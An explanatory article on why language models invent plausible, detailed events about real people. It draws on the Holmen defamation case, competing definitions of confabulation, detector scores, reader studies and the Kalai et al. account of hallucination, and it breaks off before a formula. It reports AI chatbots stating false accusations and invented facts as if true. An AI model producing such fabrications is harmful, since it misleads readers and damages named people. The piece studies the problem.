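# Specific, plausible fabrications by language models and why they are hard to catch

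## What counts as a specific, plausible fabrication?

A large language model is a program that writes text, and it is the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A false statement that a model presents as fact, with no sign of doubt, is called a hallucination. Hallucinations range from obvious nonsense to believable accounts of routine-sounding events that never happened, with real people, real places and exact dates. The believable accounts seem harder to catch. Researchers can test whether they are, and the answer may depend on whether the check is done by a human reader, by a program that inspects text or by searching the archives.

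### The Holmen case

In August 2024, a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied with an invented story in which he had killed two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill a third. In the story, the two boys were found dead in a pond near the family home in Trondheim in December 2020, and a court convicted Holmen and sentenced him to 21 years in prison. noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, reproduced the answer in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority and stated there that nobody has ever accused Holmen of any crime.

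Some of the story's details were true. Holmen's home town is Trondheim, and he has three sons. The gap between the two ages was also close to a real one, though the published complaint blacks out the true figure. The deaths, the pond, the trial, the sentence and the national press coverage were all invented. ChatGPT does not appear to have confused Holmen with another man. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that Noyb searched newspaper archives and found no real crime behind the story.

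It is less clear how the true details got in. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, noyb said Holmen had run other searches that day, including one on his brother's name, and that these produced several different false stories. The group accepted that the earlier searches could have shaped the answer about his children. Trondheim may also have been a lucky guess, since it is one of Norway's largest cities and Holmen has a Norwegian name.

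OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that has since gained online search. In its public statement, *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb confirms that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it began searching the web for people. In November 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending, with the Irish regulator now leading the case.

### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. In the complaint, noyb quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "uses what it has learned to predict the next most likely word". The software often draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

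The sentence "Niels Bohr lectured in Bergen on 12 May 1926" is invented for illustration, as are the probabilities below. Bohr was a real Danish physicist and Bergen is a real Norwegian city. After the words "Niels Bohr lectured in", a model might assign Copenhagen a probability of 30%, Göttingen 10% and Bergen 2%. If Bergen is sampled, the model generates the rest of the text as a continuation of it. The probabilities measure how well each word continues the text, and no step in the procedure checks where Bohr was that day.

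The lecture is a non-event, meaning something that could have happened but did not. The sentence about it is an entity-grounded fabrication, a false account of an event in which the people, places, institutions or works named are real. The Holmen story is another. An absurd falsehood, by contrast, contradicts common knowledge, so a reader can reject it without looking anything up. An example is the claim that Bohr lectured in Bergen to an audience of talking whales.

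### Specificity and plausibility

The Bergen sentence is both specific and plausible, and these properties are easy to confuse. Specificity is the number of details a claim contains, such as names, dates, places and figures. Plausibility is how well the claim fits what a reader already knows or a model has learned, whether or not it is true.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, give specificity a formal footing borrowed from philosophy. A claim rules out some of the ways the world might be and leaves others open, and a more precise claim leaves fewer open. "Bohr lectured in Bergen on 12 May 1926" is true in fewer possible worlds than "Bohr lectured in Bergen in 1926", which is true in fewer than "Bohr lectured outside Denmark". It follows that adding a detail can never make a claim more likely to be true:

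P(Bergen, 12 May) = P(Bergen in 1926) × P(12 May, given Bergen in 1926)

If the chance that Bohr lectured in Bergen at some point in 1926 were 1 in 50, and every day were equally likely, the chance that he lectured there on 12 May would be about 1 in 18,000. Adding the date makes the claim far less probable but hardly less plausible, because a lecture on 12 May 1926, a Wednesday, doesn't sound odd.

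A claim can also be unsupported only because it is too specific. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "overcommitment" for a claim that is more precise than the evidence allows, such as one that names the right event but gives an unsupported date. Their system splits a model's answer into single claims and writes a vaguer version of each. Depending on the evidence, it then keeps the precise version, uses the vaguer one or drops the claim. They ran it on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in reply to 2,280 prompts. About 900 of the claims lacked support as written. The published counts imply that roughly 250 of those gained support once the system removed the detail, while the other 650 lacked it even in the vaguer form. A claim about an invented event, such as the Bergen lecture, belongs with the 650 because it is still false without the date.

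Plausibility depends on who is judging. Holmen could instantly reject the story about himself because he knew his sons were alive, but a stranger in another country could not. The table below assumes a reader who knows roughly who Bohr was and nothing about his diary. All four sentences in it are invented.

| | Plausible | Absurd |
|---|---|---|
| **Few particulars** | Niels Bohr once lectured in Bergen. | Niels Bohr once lectured to talking whales. |
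| **Many particulars** | Niels Bohr lectured in Bergen on 12 May 1926. | Niels Bohr lectured to talking whales in Bergen on 12 May 1926. |

The grid has two small flaws. A vague, plausible claim is hard to make reliably false because so many things would make it true. Bohr may well have spoken in Bergen at some point, for example. The whale sentence also mentions an audience, while the plausible version does not. A careful experiment would add an audience to the plausible version, such as schoolteachers, so that the two sentences differed only in plausibility.

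Published classifications of hallucinations mostly don't treat specific, plausible fabrications as a separate category. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) groups all fabricated people, events and details together. This category includes fake court cases, which have fooled professionals, and a claim about unicorns in Atlantis in 10,000 BC. An error rate for the whole category would not show whether the believable cases are harder to spot.

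*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to describing entity-grounded fabrication. It separates a "fabricated entity", such as an underwater crystal network called the Sapphire Lattice that supposedly turns tropical seas turquoise, from a "fictional attribution", which makes up information about something real, such as Tsar Nicholas II secretly negotiating with the British government over a new form of monarchy. But the second category also includes invented quotations, and it covers only claims that reliable sources can neither confirm nor refute. The Bergen sentence would no longer qualify if a surviving diary put Bohr in Copenhagen on 12 May. The distinction seems to matter for detection, since the paper's 14-billion-parameter detector correctly labelled 55 of 74 fabricated entities but only 37 of 67 fictional attributions. These samples are small, and the detector may have flagged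 some of the misses as another kind of error.

### What "confabulation" means, and to whom

Much of the research on detection uses the word "confabulation", which comes from clinical neurology. There it refers to false accounts that patients give of their own past without meaning to deceive. Language model researchers have given the word conflicting meanings.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that sets the software's random draws. Asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of the protein KRAS, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The definition deliberately excludes mistakes a model makes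 every time because its training data contained them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" in much the same way.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify errors mainly by whether they persist when the question is asked again. They take a question with a known correct answer and ask it in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and different settings for random sampling. If the original answer was wrong but any variation produces the right one, they call the error a "semantic illusion", on the grounds that the model had the knowledge and misapplied it. If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. If every answer is wrong but at least one expresses doubt, they do not count it as a hallucination. The sotorasib error, a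 clear confabulation under the 2024 definition, would therefore be a semantic illusion under the 2026 one, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

The label also depends on how many paraphrases the researchers try, since adding more can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The instructions matter even more. On two fairly small models, 36% of the wrongly answered questions counted as confabulations when every prompt demanded an answer. When Kim and colleagues added a prompt that allowed the model to say it did not know, the share fell to 4%, and nearly all the questions that lost the label were reclassified as expressed uncertainty.

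*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) classifies hallucinations with a sentence encoder rather than by asking the model the same question repeatedly. The encoder turns each text into a list of numbers that gives its position in a space, where texts with similar wording and subject matter are near each other. Suitable answers to a question occupy a region of that space. Confabulations, such as invented institutions, redefined technical terms and made-up mechanisms, lie outside the region. Marín treats a wrong answer inside the region as a separate type, a factual error within the frame. For example, "Sydney" as the capital of Australia sits about where "Canberra" does. Most entity-grounded fabrications would probably fall inside the region too, because they use the right sort of names in the right sort of sentence.

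The definitions differ widely, as one question shows. Suppose archival records show that Bohr lectured in Copenhagen on 12 May 1926, and someone asks a model where he lectured that day.

| The model's answers | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | For Kim and colleagues? | For Marín? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bergen" every time, however the question is worded | No | Yes | No |
| A different real city each time, never Copenhagen | Yes | Yes | No |
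| "Bergen" at first, "Copenhagen" on some later tries | Yes | No | No |
| The same invented institute every time | No | Yes | Yes |

An invented event can fall under any of the three definitions, or under none. A detector that looks for disagreement between repeated answers would catch the invention when the city changes from one answer to the next, but miss it when the answer is always "Bergen". Farquhar and colleagues would regard that miss as outside their target, while Kim and colleagues would count it as a failure. Averaging the two groups' results on "confabulations" would therefore combine measurements of different things.

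Questions about events that never happened are also difficult to score. If someone asks what Bohr talked about in Bergen that day, the best reply is that no such lecture appears on record, but a scoring scheme could easily count that reply as expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by using trivia questions with short, verifiable answers. The Holmen story is also hard to classify. The other false stories that day came at least partly from different questions, so they do not show whether the answer about Holmen was arbitrary.

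The meaning of "plausible" also varies. *ReFACT* (2025), a test set of scientific errors, describes confabulation as fluent text that suits its context and contains subtle mistakes, which is close to the everyday sense of the word. Kim and colleagues define plausibility as confidence, because nearly everything a modern model writes is fluent. By that definition, the talking whales are plausible as long as the model mentions them without hedging. Marín defines plausibility as closeness to the topic.

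Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" means either. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 conference papers with the term in the title and found that 35% used it only for confident errors, 40% used it for any factual error, and most of the rest used it for text that departs from a source document.

### How to read a detector's score

A detector gives each statement a score, with higher scores meaning more suspect. The usual measure of its performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false statement a higher score than a randomly chosen true one.

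Suppose a detector scores three true statements about Bohr at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. It scores three false ones as follows: the talking whales at 0.9, the Bergen lecture at 0.6, and a similar invented lecture in Stavanger at 0.4. That makes nine pairs of one false and one true statement. The whales outscore all three true statements. Bergen and Stavanger each outscore two. The false statement wins seven pairs out of nine, so the AUROC is 0.78. (A tie would count as half a win.)

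Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues report 0.79 for their method, which is well above chance but well short of reliable. That figure covers all wrong answers, including the consistent ones that their definition of confabulation excludes. A figure below 0.5 means the detector ranks answers in the wrong order more often than not. When Marín tested common misconceptions, a standard program that judges whether one text follows from another scored 0.31, because it usually rated the false answer as safer.

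An average AUROC can hide how much worse a detector does on believable fabrications than on unbelievable ones. In the Bohr example, the overall AUROC is 0.78. The detector scores 1 on the whales but only 0.67 on the two believable lectures, where it ranks four of the six pairs correctly.

An AUROC also doesn't give the number of false alarms, which depends on where the user sets the threshold and how common falsehoods are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are false, and the threshold is set so that the detector flags 70% of the false statements and 20% of the true ones. It will flag 225 statements, of which only 35, fewer than one in six, are false.

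## How often do readers notice, and why does detail convince them?

Researchers can score readers much as they score detectors, by showing people a mix of true and false answers and counting how often they suspect the false ones. Readers seem to miss believable falsehoods more often than outlandish ones. The effect of detail is less clear, because experiments with language models have mostly varied other things. The best evidence on detail comes from older research in psychology.

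### An early test with 419 readers

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested 419 adults in the United States on answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a standard test set built around things people commonly get wrong, and had the model answer each in three ways.

The first answer was true, and the researchers checked it against other sources. They then gave it back to the model and told the model, as part of a game, to falsify it. They asked for minor changes or an exciting twist in a subtle fabrication, and for substantial and noticeable falsehoods in a gross one. In both cases, they told the model to keep the answer believable. For Napoleon's height, the true answer gave 5 feet 6.5 inches, the subtle fabrication 5 feet 4 inches, and the gross one 7 feet 2 inches.

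Each participant read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated them on a five-point scale from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate", with "unsure" in the middle. Nahar and colleagues counted the top two ratings as correct for a true answer and the bottom two as correct for a false one. Someone who picked ratings at random would therefore be right 40% of the time.

| | Judged accurate | Unsure | Judged inaccurate |
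|---|---|---|---|
| **True answers** | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| **Subtle fabrications** | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| **Gross fabrications** | 25% | 22% | 53% |

Readers accepted nearly half of the subtle fabrications and a quarter of the gross ones. Their success rate on the subtle ones was 29%, below the 40% expected from guessing. They tended to believe whatever they read, which raises the score on true answers and lowers it on false ones, so the 29% doesn't show that they were worse than chance at telling true from false.

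That lean doesn't affect the AUROC. If we treat the three columns as levels of suspicion, a random subtle fabrication gets a more suspicious rating than a random true answer about 43% of the time, and the two tie about 42% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of roughly 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.78 for gross fabrications. These figures are approximate because they pool all participants and ignore the difference between "somewhat" and "completely". They still show that readers did better than chance on both kinds, but clearly worse on subtle fabrications than on gross ones.

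About half of the participants saw a warning beside every answer, modelled on ChatGPT's own notice, that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. These readers judged 32% of subtle fabrications inaccurate, compared with 25% among readers who saw no warning, and 57% of gross fabrications, compared with 48%. Both groups accepted 72% of the true answers, so the warning did not make people more suspicious of accurate information. It helped only modestly, though, as warned readers still failed to reject two thirds of the subtle fabrications. They clicked "dislike" on false answers more often than unwarned readers did, but liked and shared them about as much.

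At the end, participants chose reasons for their suspicions from a list. About 71% chose unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. They answered once for the whole session, so their reasons can't be matched to particular answers. The last two reasons fit the seven-foot Napoleon better than the invented Bergen lecture, which is neither illogical nor absurd. The lecture is hard to verify without research, but so is almost any true statement about what a physicist did on a particular day in 1926.

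The experiment's subtle fabrications were altered facts rather than invented events, which is an important gap. Many readers have some idea of Napoleon's height, and some may have accepted 5 feet 4 inches because they already believed, wrongly, that he was very short. Few readers have any belief about Bohr's movements in May 1926. That might make them easier to fool, or it might lead more of them to answer "unsure".

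Nahar and colleagues also varied how believable the answers were without controlling how many specific details they contained. Some gross fabrications added details. For example, one changed the colour white to neon green and called it a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of plausibility, but provide little evidence about the effect of specificity.

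The age of the model is another limitation. Nahar and colleagues expected newer models to be only slightly more convincing, citing research in which credibility rose by less with each larger version of GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it is a weak guide to how convincing a 2026 model can be. The participants were also untrained, but judges, peer reviewers and editors have missed fabrications too.

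### What users say they notice

Outside an experiment, nobody tells readers that a third of the answers are subtly false. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked people about their everyday use of ChatGPT. Their online survey of mostly open questions had 192 respondents, nearly all from Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

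Among those who had, 58% said the main giveaway was poor content, such as inconsistent or wrong answers. Another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Asked whether they checked the model's answers, 38% said always, 51% sometimes and 11% never. One respondent explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me."

That is a sensible way to save time, and it would catch the talking whales, but it would miss the Bergen lecture because nothing about the lecture seems wrong or unclear. Under such a rule, a reader who believes a plausible fabrication also decides that it needs no checking.

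Survey respondents can report only the errors they noticed, so the 58% leaves out hallucinations that convinced them. One respondent wrote that they had noticed no hallucinations but could not rule out having been affected.

The figures for checking may also be too high. Ryser and colleagues found that some respondents who said they always checked also admitted to relying uncritically on ChatGPT's summaries. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without verifying its accuracy.

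### Confident wording and longer explanations

Readers who can't assess an answer's claims can still judge it by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered the exam-style multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered the trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models ranged from very unsure to very sure, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

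When the models explained their answers in their usual style, the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained some information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey to readers.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the models' internal probabilities. They also varied the length. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

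The participants trusted answers worded as "sure" most, "somewhat sure" less, and "not sure" least. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more than those with shorter ones, and answers with any explanation more than those with none. The extra text did not help them pick out the wrong answers. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference between the two.

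This may also apply to fabricated detail, but length is not the same as specificity. The added words were largely reasoning, such as why two carts that collide and stick together must move at the same velocity, whereas the details added to an invented lecture are names and dates. Readers might find a long argument convincing for reasons that don't apply to a long list of details, for example because somebody seems to have worked the problem through.

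The same data suggest a possible remedy. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, with hedges where confidence was low. On those trials, participants separated right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the usual explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in only 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

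A reader who doubts an invented event, such as a lecture by Bohr in Bergen, has avoided the error and may not need a better answer. Honest hedging could therefore help more against invented events than these results imply, provided that the model hedges in the right places.

Automated help can also make people overconfident. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. Their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for the judgements they got wrong.

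### Why a fuller story feels more likely

An added detail can make a claim seem more likely, even though it never makes the claim more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power. They were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

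Another of their experiments comes closer to fabricated events. In April 1982, one group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. A second group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood with the same death toll. The estimates averaged (geometric mean) 2.2% for the flood alone and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although the second event is just one way for the first to happen.

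Professional forecasters did no better. At a congress in Istanbul, one group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people often judge probability by how well a story fits their idea of a person or of how the world works. Adding a cause makes an outcome easier to picture. In another problem, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When the list said only that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the list said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police.

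Added detail has to fit the story to be convincing. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the sketch of Linda's character and called her only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the options correctly. In a problem about heart attacks, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age was that of a second, unrelated man, the figure dropped to 29%. Detail seems to persuade mainly by making a story more coherent, which suggests that specific claims convince readers largely because they seem more plausible.

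The Bohr example shows how much the two kinds of likelihood could differ. As before, suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that he lectured in Bergen in 1926. If he did, suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that he stopped there on his way home from a meeting in Oslo and, if both are true, a 1 in 4 chance that the local museum had invited him to explain the new quantum theory. For the felt likelihood, suppose that each detail multiplies the reader's estimate by about 1.4 (3.1 ÷ 2.2), as the earthquake did for the flood.

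| Claim | Actual probability | Felt likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr lectured in Bergen in 1926 | 2% | 2% |
| ... on his way home from a meeting in Oslo | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| ... at the invitation of the museum, to explain quantum theory | 0.1% | 4% |

After two details, the reader's estimate is 40 times too high. The figures are illustrative, and a second or third detail may not raise the estimate as much as the first. Most of the gap comes from the falling probability in the middle column, so the gap would be large even if the details didn't change the reader's estimate.

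Critics have questioned whether the Linda result shows an error in reasoning. When "bank teller" appears beside "bank teller and feminist", a reader may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this and tried several other versions. When participants rated each statement on a scale instead of choosing between them, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the plain statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% did. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the figure was 36%.

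Dulany and Hilton (1991) argued in *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy* that the judgement counts as a fallacy only if the participant understood the plain statement in its strict logical sense. They therefore studied how people interpreted the statements in four of Tversky and Kahneman's tasks. Far fewer people make the error when a problem asks how many people in a group fit each description, rather than how probable each description is.

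The objection about wording mostly doesn't apply to the flood experiment, because no student saw both versions. But some students who read the earthquake version may not have thought of earthquakes as a cause of floods. They might sensibly have raised their estimate for floods in general after reading it, so that group's answers were not necessarily irrational.

The outcome is much the same either way for someone reading a fabrication. Like the second group, the reader sees only the detailed story and has no plain version to compare it with. The detail about the museum gives a reason for Bohr's visit that the reader had not considered, which makes the visit easier to believe.

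### Trivial detail and the credible witness

Details can also persuade when they explain nothing, if they suggest that the person giving them has a good memory. Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus tested this in 1989, and Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* later summarised the experiment. Students acting as jurors read about a criminal trial in which the prosecution's eyewitness identified the defendant as the culprit and the defence's eyewitness was sure it was someone else.

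The defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" in one version, and a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi in the other. When the prosecution witness admitted she could not remember the items, 47% of the students who read the vague version voted to convict, compared with 6% of those who read the detailed version.

The effect depended on that admission. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the detail about the sweets and the drink made no statistically significant difference. The students seem to have taken the detail as a sign that one witness had a better memory than the other, including for the culprit's face. *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988) had also found that, in a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, judgements of credibility and negligence shifted with how detailed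 each side's account was compared with the other's.

A person falsely accused by a chatbot would do badly in such a contest. The story about Holmen included a pond, a month and a prison sentence, while the truthful reply is only that none of it happened. That reply can't be as detailed because there is no event to describe.

The evidence for this effect is mixed, however. Bell reports that he and a colleague later ran four studies on whether minor details make a person seem more honest, and that none found a statistically significant effect. He also points to a 1981 experiment in which witnesses who identified the right culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than those who picked the wrong person. Trivial detail may therefore be a poor guide to whether a witness is right about what matters. The mock trials also concern human memory, and a reader who knows that ChatGPT witnessed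 nothing may not draw the same inference.

### A wrong name that fits

Even readers who know the truth can miss a false detail. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", although they know Noah built the Ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. Erickson and Mattson had told participants that some questions might be faulty, but across four questions of this kind, participants who knew the relevant facts still gave the ordinary answer 52% of the time.

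People miss the wrong name because it resembles the right one. Moses, like Noah, is a male leader from the Bible. The closer the two names are in meaning, the more often people miss the switch. When Erickson and Mattson asked about Nixon instead, the illusion disappeared. People can also miss the error when Louis Armstrong replaces Neil Armstrong in a mention of his famous line on first setting foot on the moon. The usual explanation is that people compare a sentence only roughly with what they remember, and accept it if enough of the parts match.

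How often people fall for the illusion depends on the task. The error rate fell to 27% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name. People don't seem to make the mistake out of politeness towards the questioner, since they still make it when "can't say" is a printed option. Experts make it less often in their own field.

*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports two experiments in which a hard-to-read font also made people more likely to spot the wrong name. But the font made them less likely to answer the question correctly when the name was right, so part of the gain may reflect general caution. Language models, by contrast, produce grammatical, orderly text that is easy to read.

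The Moses illusion explains why readers miss an altered fact better than it explains why they believe in an invented event. It occurs only when readers have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it, and most readers know nothing about Bohr's diary. But it does weaken the main reason to expect detail to expose a fabrication.

Each false detail gives readers another chance to recognise a mistake. Suppose a fabricated account contains ten false details, and a reader has an independent 5% chance of knowing enough to reject each one. The chance that the reader could reject at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a vague account containing a single false detail. If the reader overlooks half of the errors they could have caught, roughly as in the Moses experiment, the 40% falls to about 22%, which is still over four times the 5% for the vague account.

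So specificity can help even a careless reader who knows something about the subject, but not a reader who knows nothing about any of the details.

### When detail is good evidence

People are sometimes right to trust a detailed account. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran nine studies in which people judged honest and dishonest statements. In the first three, the statements came from students describing what they had been doing on campus. Half told the truth, while the other half had just staged the theft of an exam paper and made up an alibi.

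Participants who could use any cue did no better than chance at telling honest statements from deceptive ones. Others had to judge only how detailed each statement was, and they consistently rated the honest statements as more detailed. Across the studies, these ratings alone correctly classified 59% to 79% of statements.

The cue works because inventing details is hard for a human liar. An honest student can remember the walk across campus, while a liar has to make up each detail and keep the story consistent. Verifiable details are also risky for the liar, since a camera, a receipt or a witness might contradict them. Trained coders found an average of 8.3 verifiable details in the honest alibis and 3.5 in the false ones.

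Bayes' rule shows how much such a cue is worth. The odds that an account is honest, after someone has noticed that it is detailed, are:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of honest accounts that are detailed ÷ share of false accounts that are detailed)

In the sixth study, interviewers scored live accounts for detail from 0 to 10 and treated a score of six or more as a sign of honesty. Scores that high went to 91% of the honest accounts and 33% of the false ones. Honest accounts were thus about 2.8 times as likely to reach that score, so if honest and false accounts were equally common, a detailed account would have almost a three in four chance of being honest.

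This doesn't contradict the conjunction rule. Each detail added to an alibi lowers the probability, before anyone tells the story, that events happened exactly that way. Once someone has told it, though, the amount of detail is evidence about the teller. Both calculations can be correct, but readers go wrong when they apply the second to a source for which the ratio is close to 1, meaning it is about as likely to give that much detail when its account is false as when it is true.

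The strength of the effect in people is also in doubt. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the last two studies with 549 new participants. Those studies had compared judging by detail alone with judging by four cues, including detail. With an explicit rule for turning the detail score into a verdict, detail alone still did better, but only by 67% to 64%, compared with 66% to 59% originally. Without the rule, detail alone scored 62%, slightly below the four cues together. They did not repeat the comparison with unguided judgement, which had produced the more striking of the original findings.

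Verschuere and colleagues list further limits of their work. Their participants lied because they were told to, and liars with more at stake might add more detail to their stories. The statements also described events that the speakers claimed to have just experienced. The sentence about Bohr does not describe personal experience, and an honest encyclopaedia entry can be brief.

The unguided participants' results raise a question about whether detail generally convinces people. The honest statements were more detailed, so readers who naturally trusted detail should have done better than chance. They apparently gave detail little weight, or let weaker cues override it. That fits the mixed results on trivial testimony, and it suggests that detail persuades under particular conditions, such as when it supplies a cause or when a rival account lacks it.

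The reasons detail is a useful cue in people's accounts don't apply to a language model's. A model generates "12 May 1926" by the same procedure whether or not Bohr was in Bergen. It neither remembers the day nor fears that a witness will contradict it. People can also use a model to make their own lies harder to detect. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), judges who relied on detail did no better than chance after a model rewrote the lies. If a model's false accounts are as detailed as its true ones, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and noticing the detail should not make a reader more inclined to believe the account.

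## Why do language models invent events around real names?

Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, completed his doctoral dissertation in 2001. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports what three chatbots answered when asked for the dissertation's title. ChatGPT named "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods and placed it at Harvard in 2005. Llama gave one about learning to play games and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong.

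The man and the universities are real, and the titles suit his field, so a stranger would have no reason to doubt any of the answers. Two lines of research help explain these answers: a statistical one on how developers train and test models, and another on what happens inside a model when it processes a familiar name.

### Writing is at least as hard as checking

Developers first train a model to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which further training turns into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues begin with the base model and assume, generously, that every statement in the training text is true.

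"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing true statements with sorting a mixed pile of statements into true and false. A model that could write without error could also sort the pile, because the probability it gives each statement can serve as a sorting rule. Writing without error is therefore at least as hard as sorting.

To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Half of the test pile comes from the same source as the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. The rule accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any base model:

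error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model generates is false. The last term, δ, measures calibration at the threshold. It is the gap between the share of real text and the share of the model's own output that the rule accepts.

The factor of two is easiest to see when the rule wrongly accepts a false statement. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test pile, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The rule can also wrongly reject true statements. A calibrated model still assigns the rejected statements as a group their proper share of the total probability. Each true statement in that group gets very little, so most of the group's share goes to false ones.

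Calibration is an essential condition. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would not resemble the training text, so δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if the model's output fell above the threshold too often or too rarely, scaling those probabilities down or up would fit the text better.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

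### The birthday example

Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from other words, but birthdays follow no such rules. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary, and nobody can work it out from the name. A model with no information about someone's birthday can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365, so if it names a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

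How often this happens depends on how many people are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate that number from the facts that appear only once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20%. By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people the text never mentions. A model could get those people's birthdays wrong even if it had memorised every birthday in the training text.

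The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

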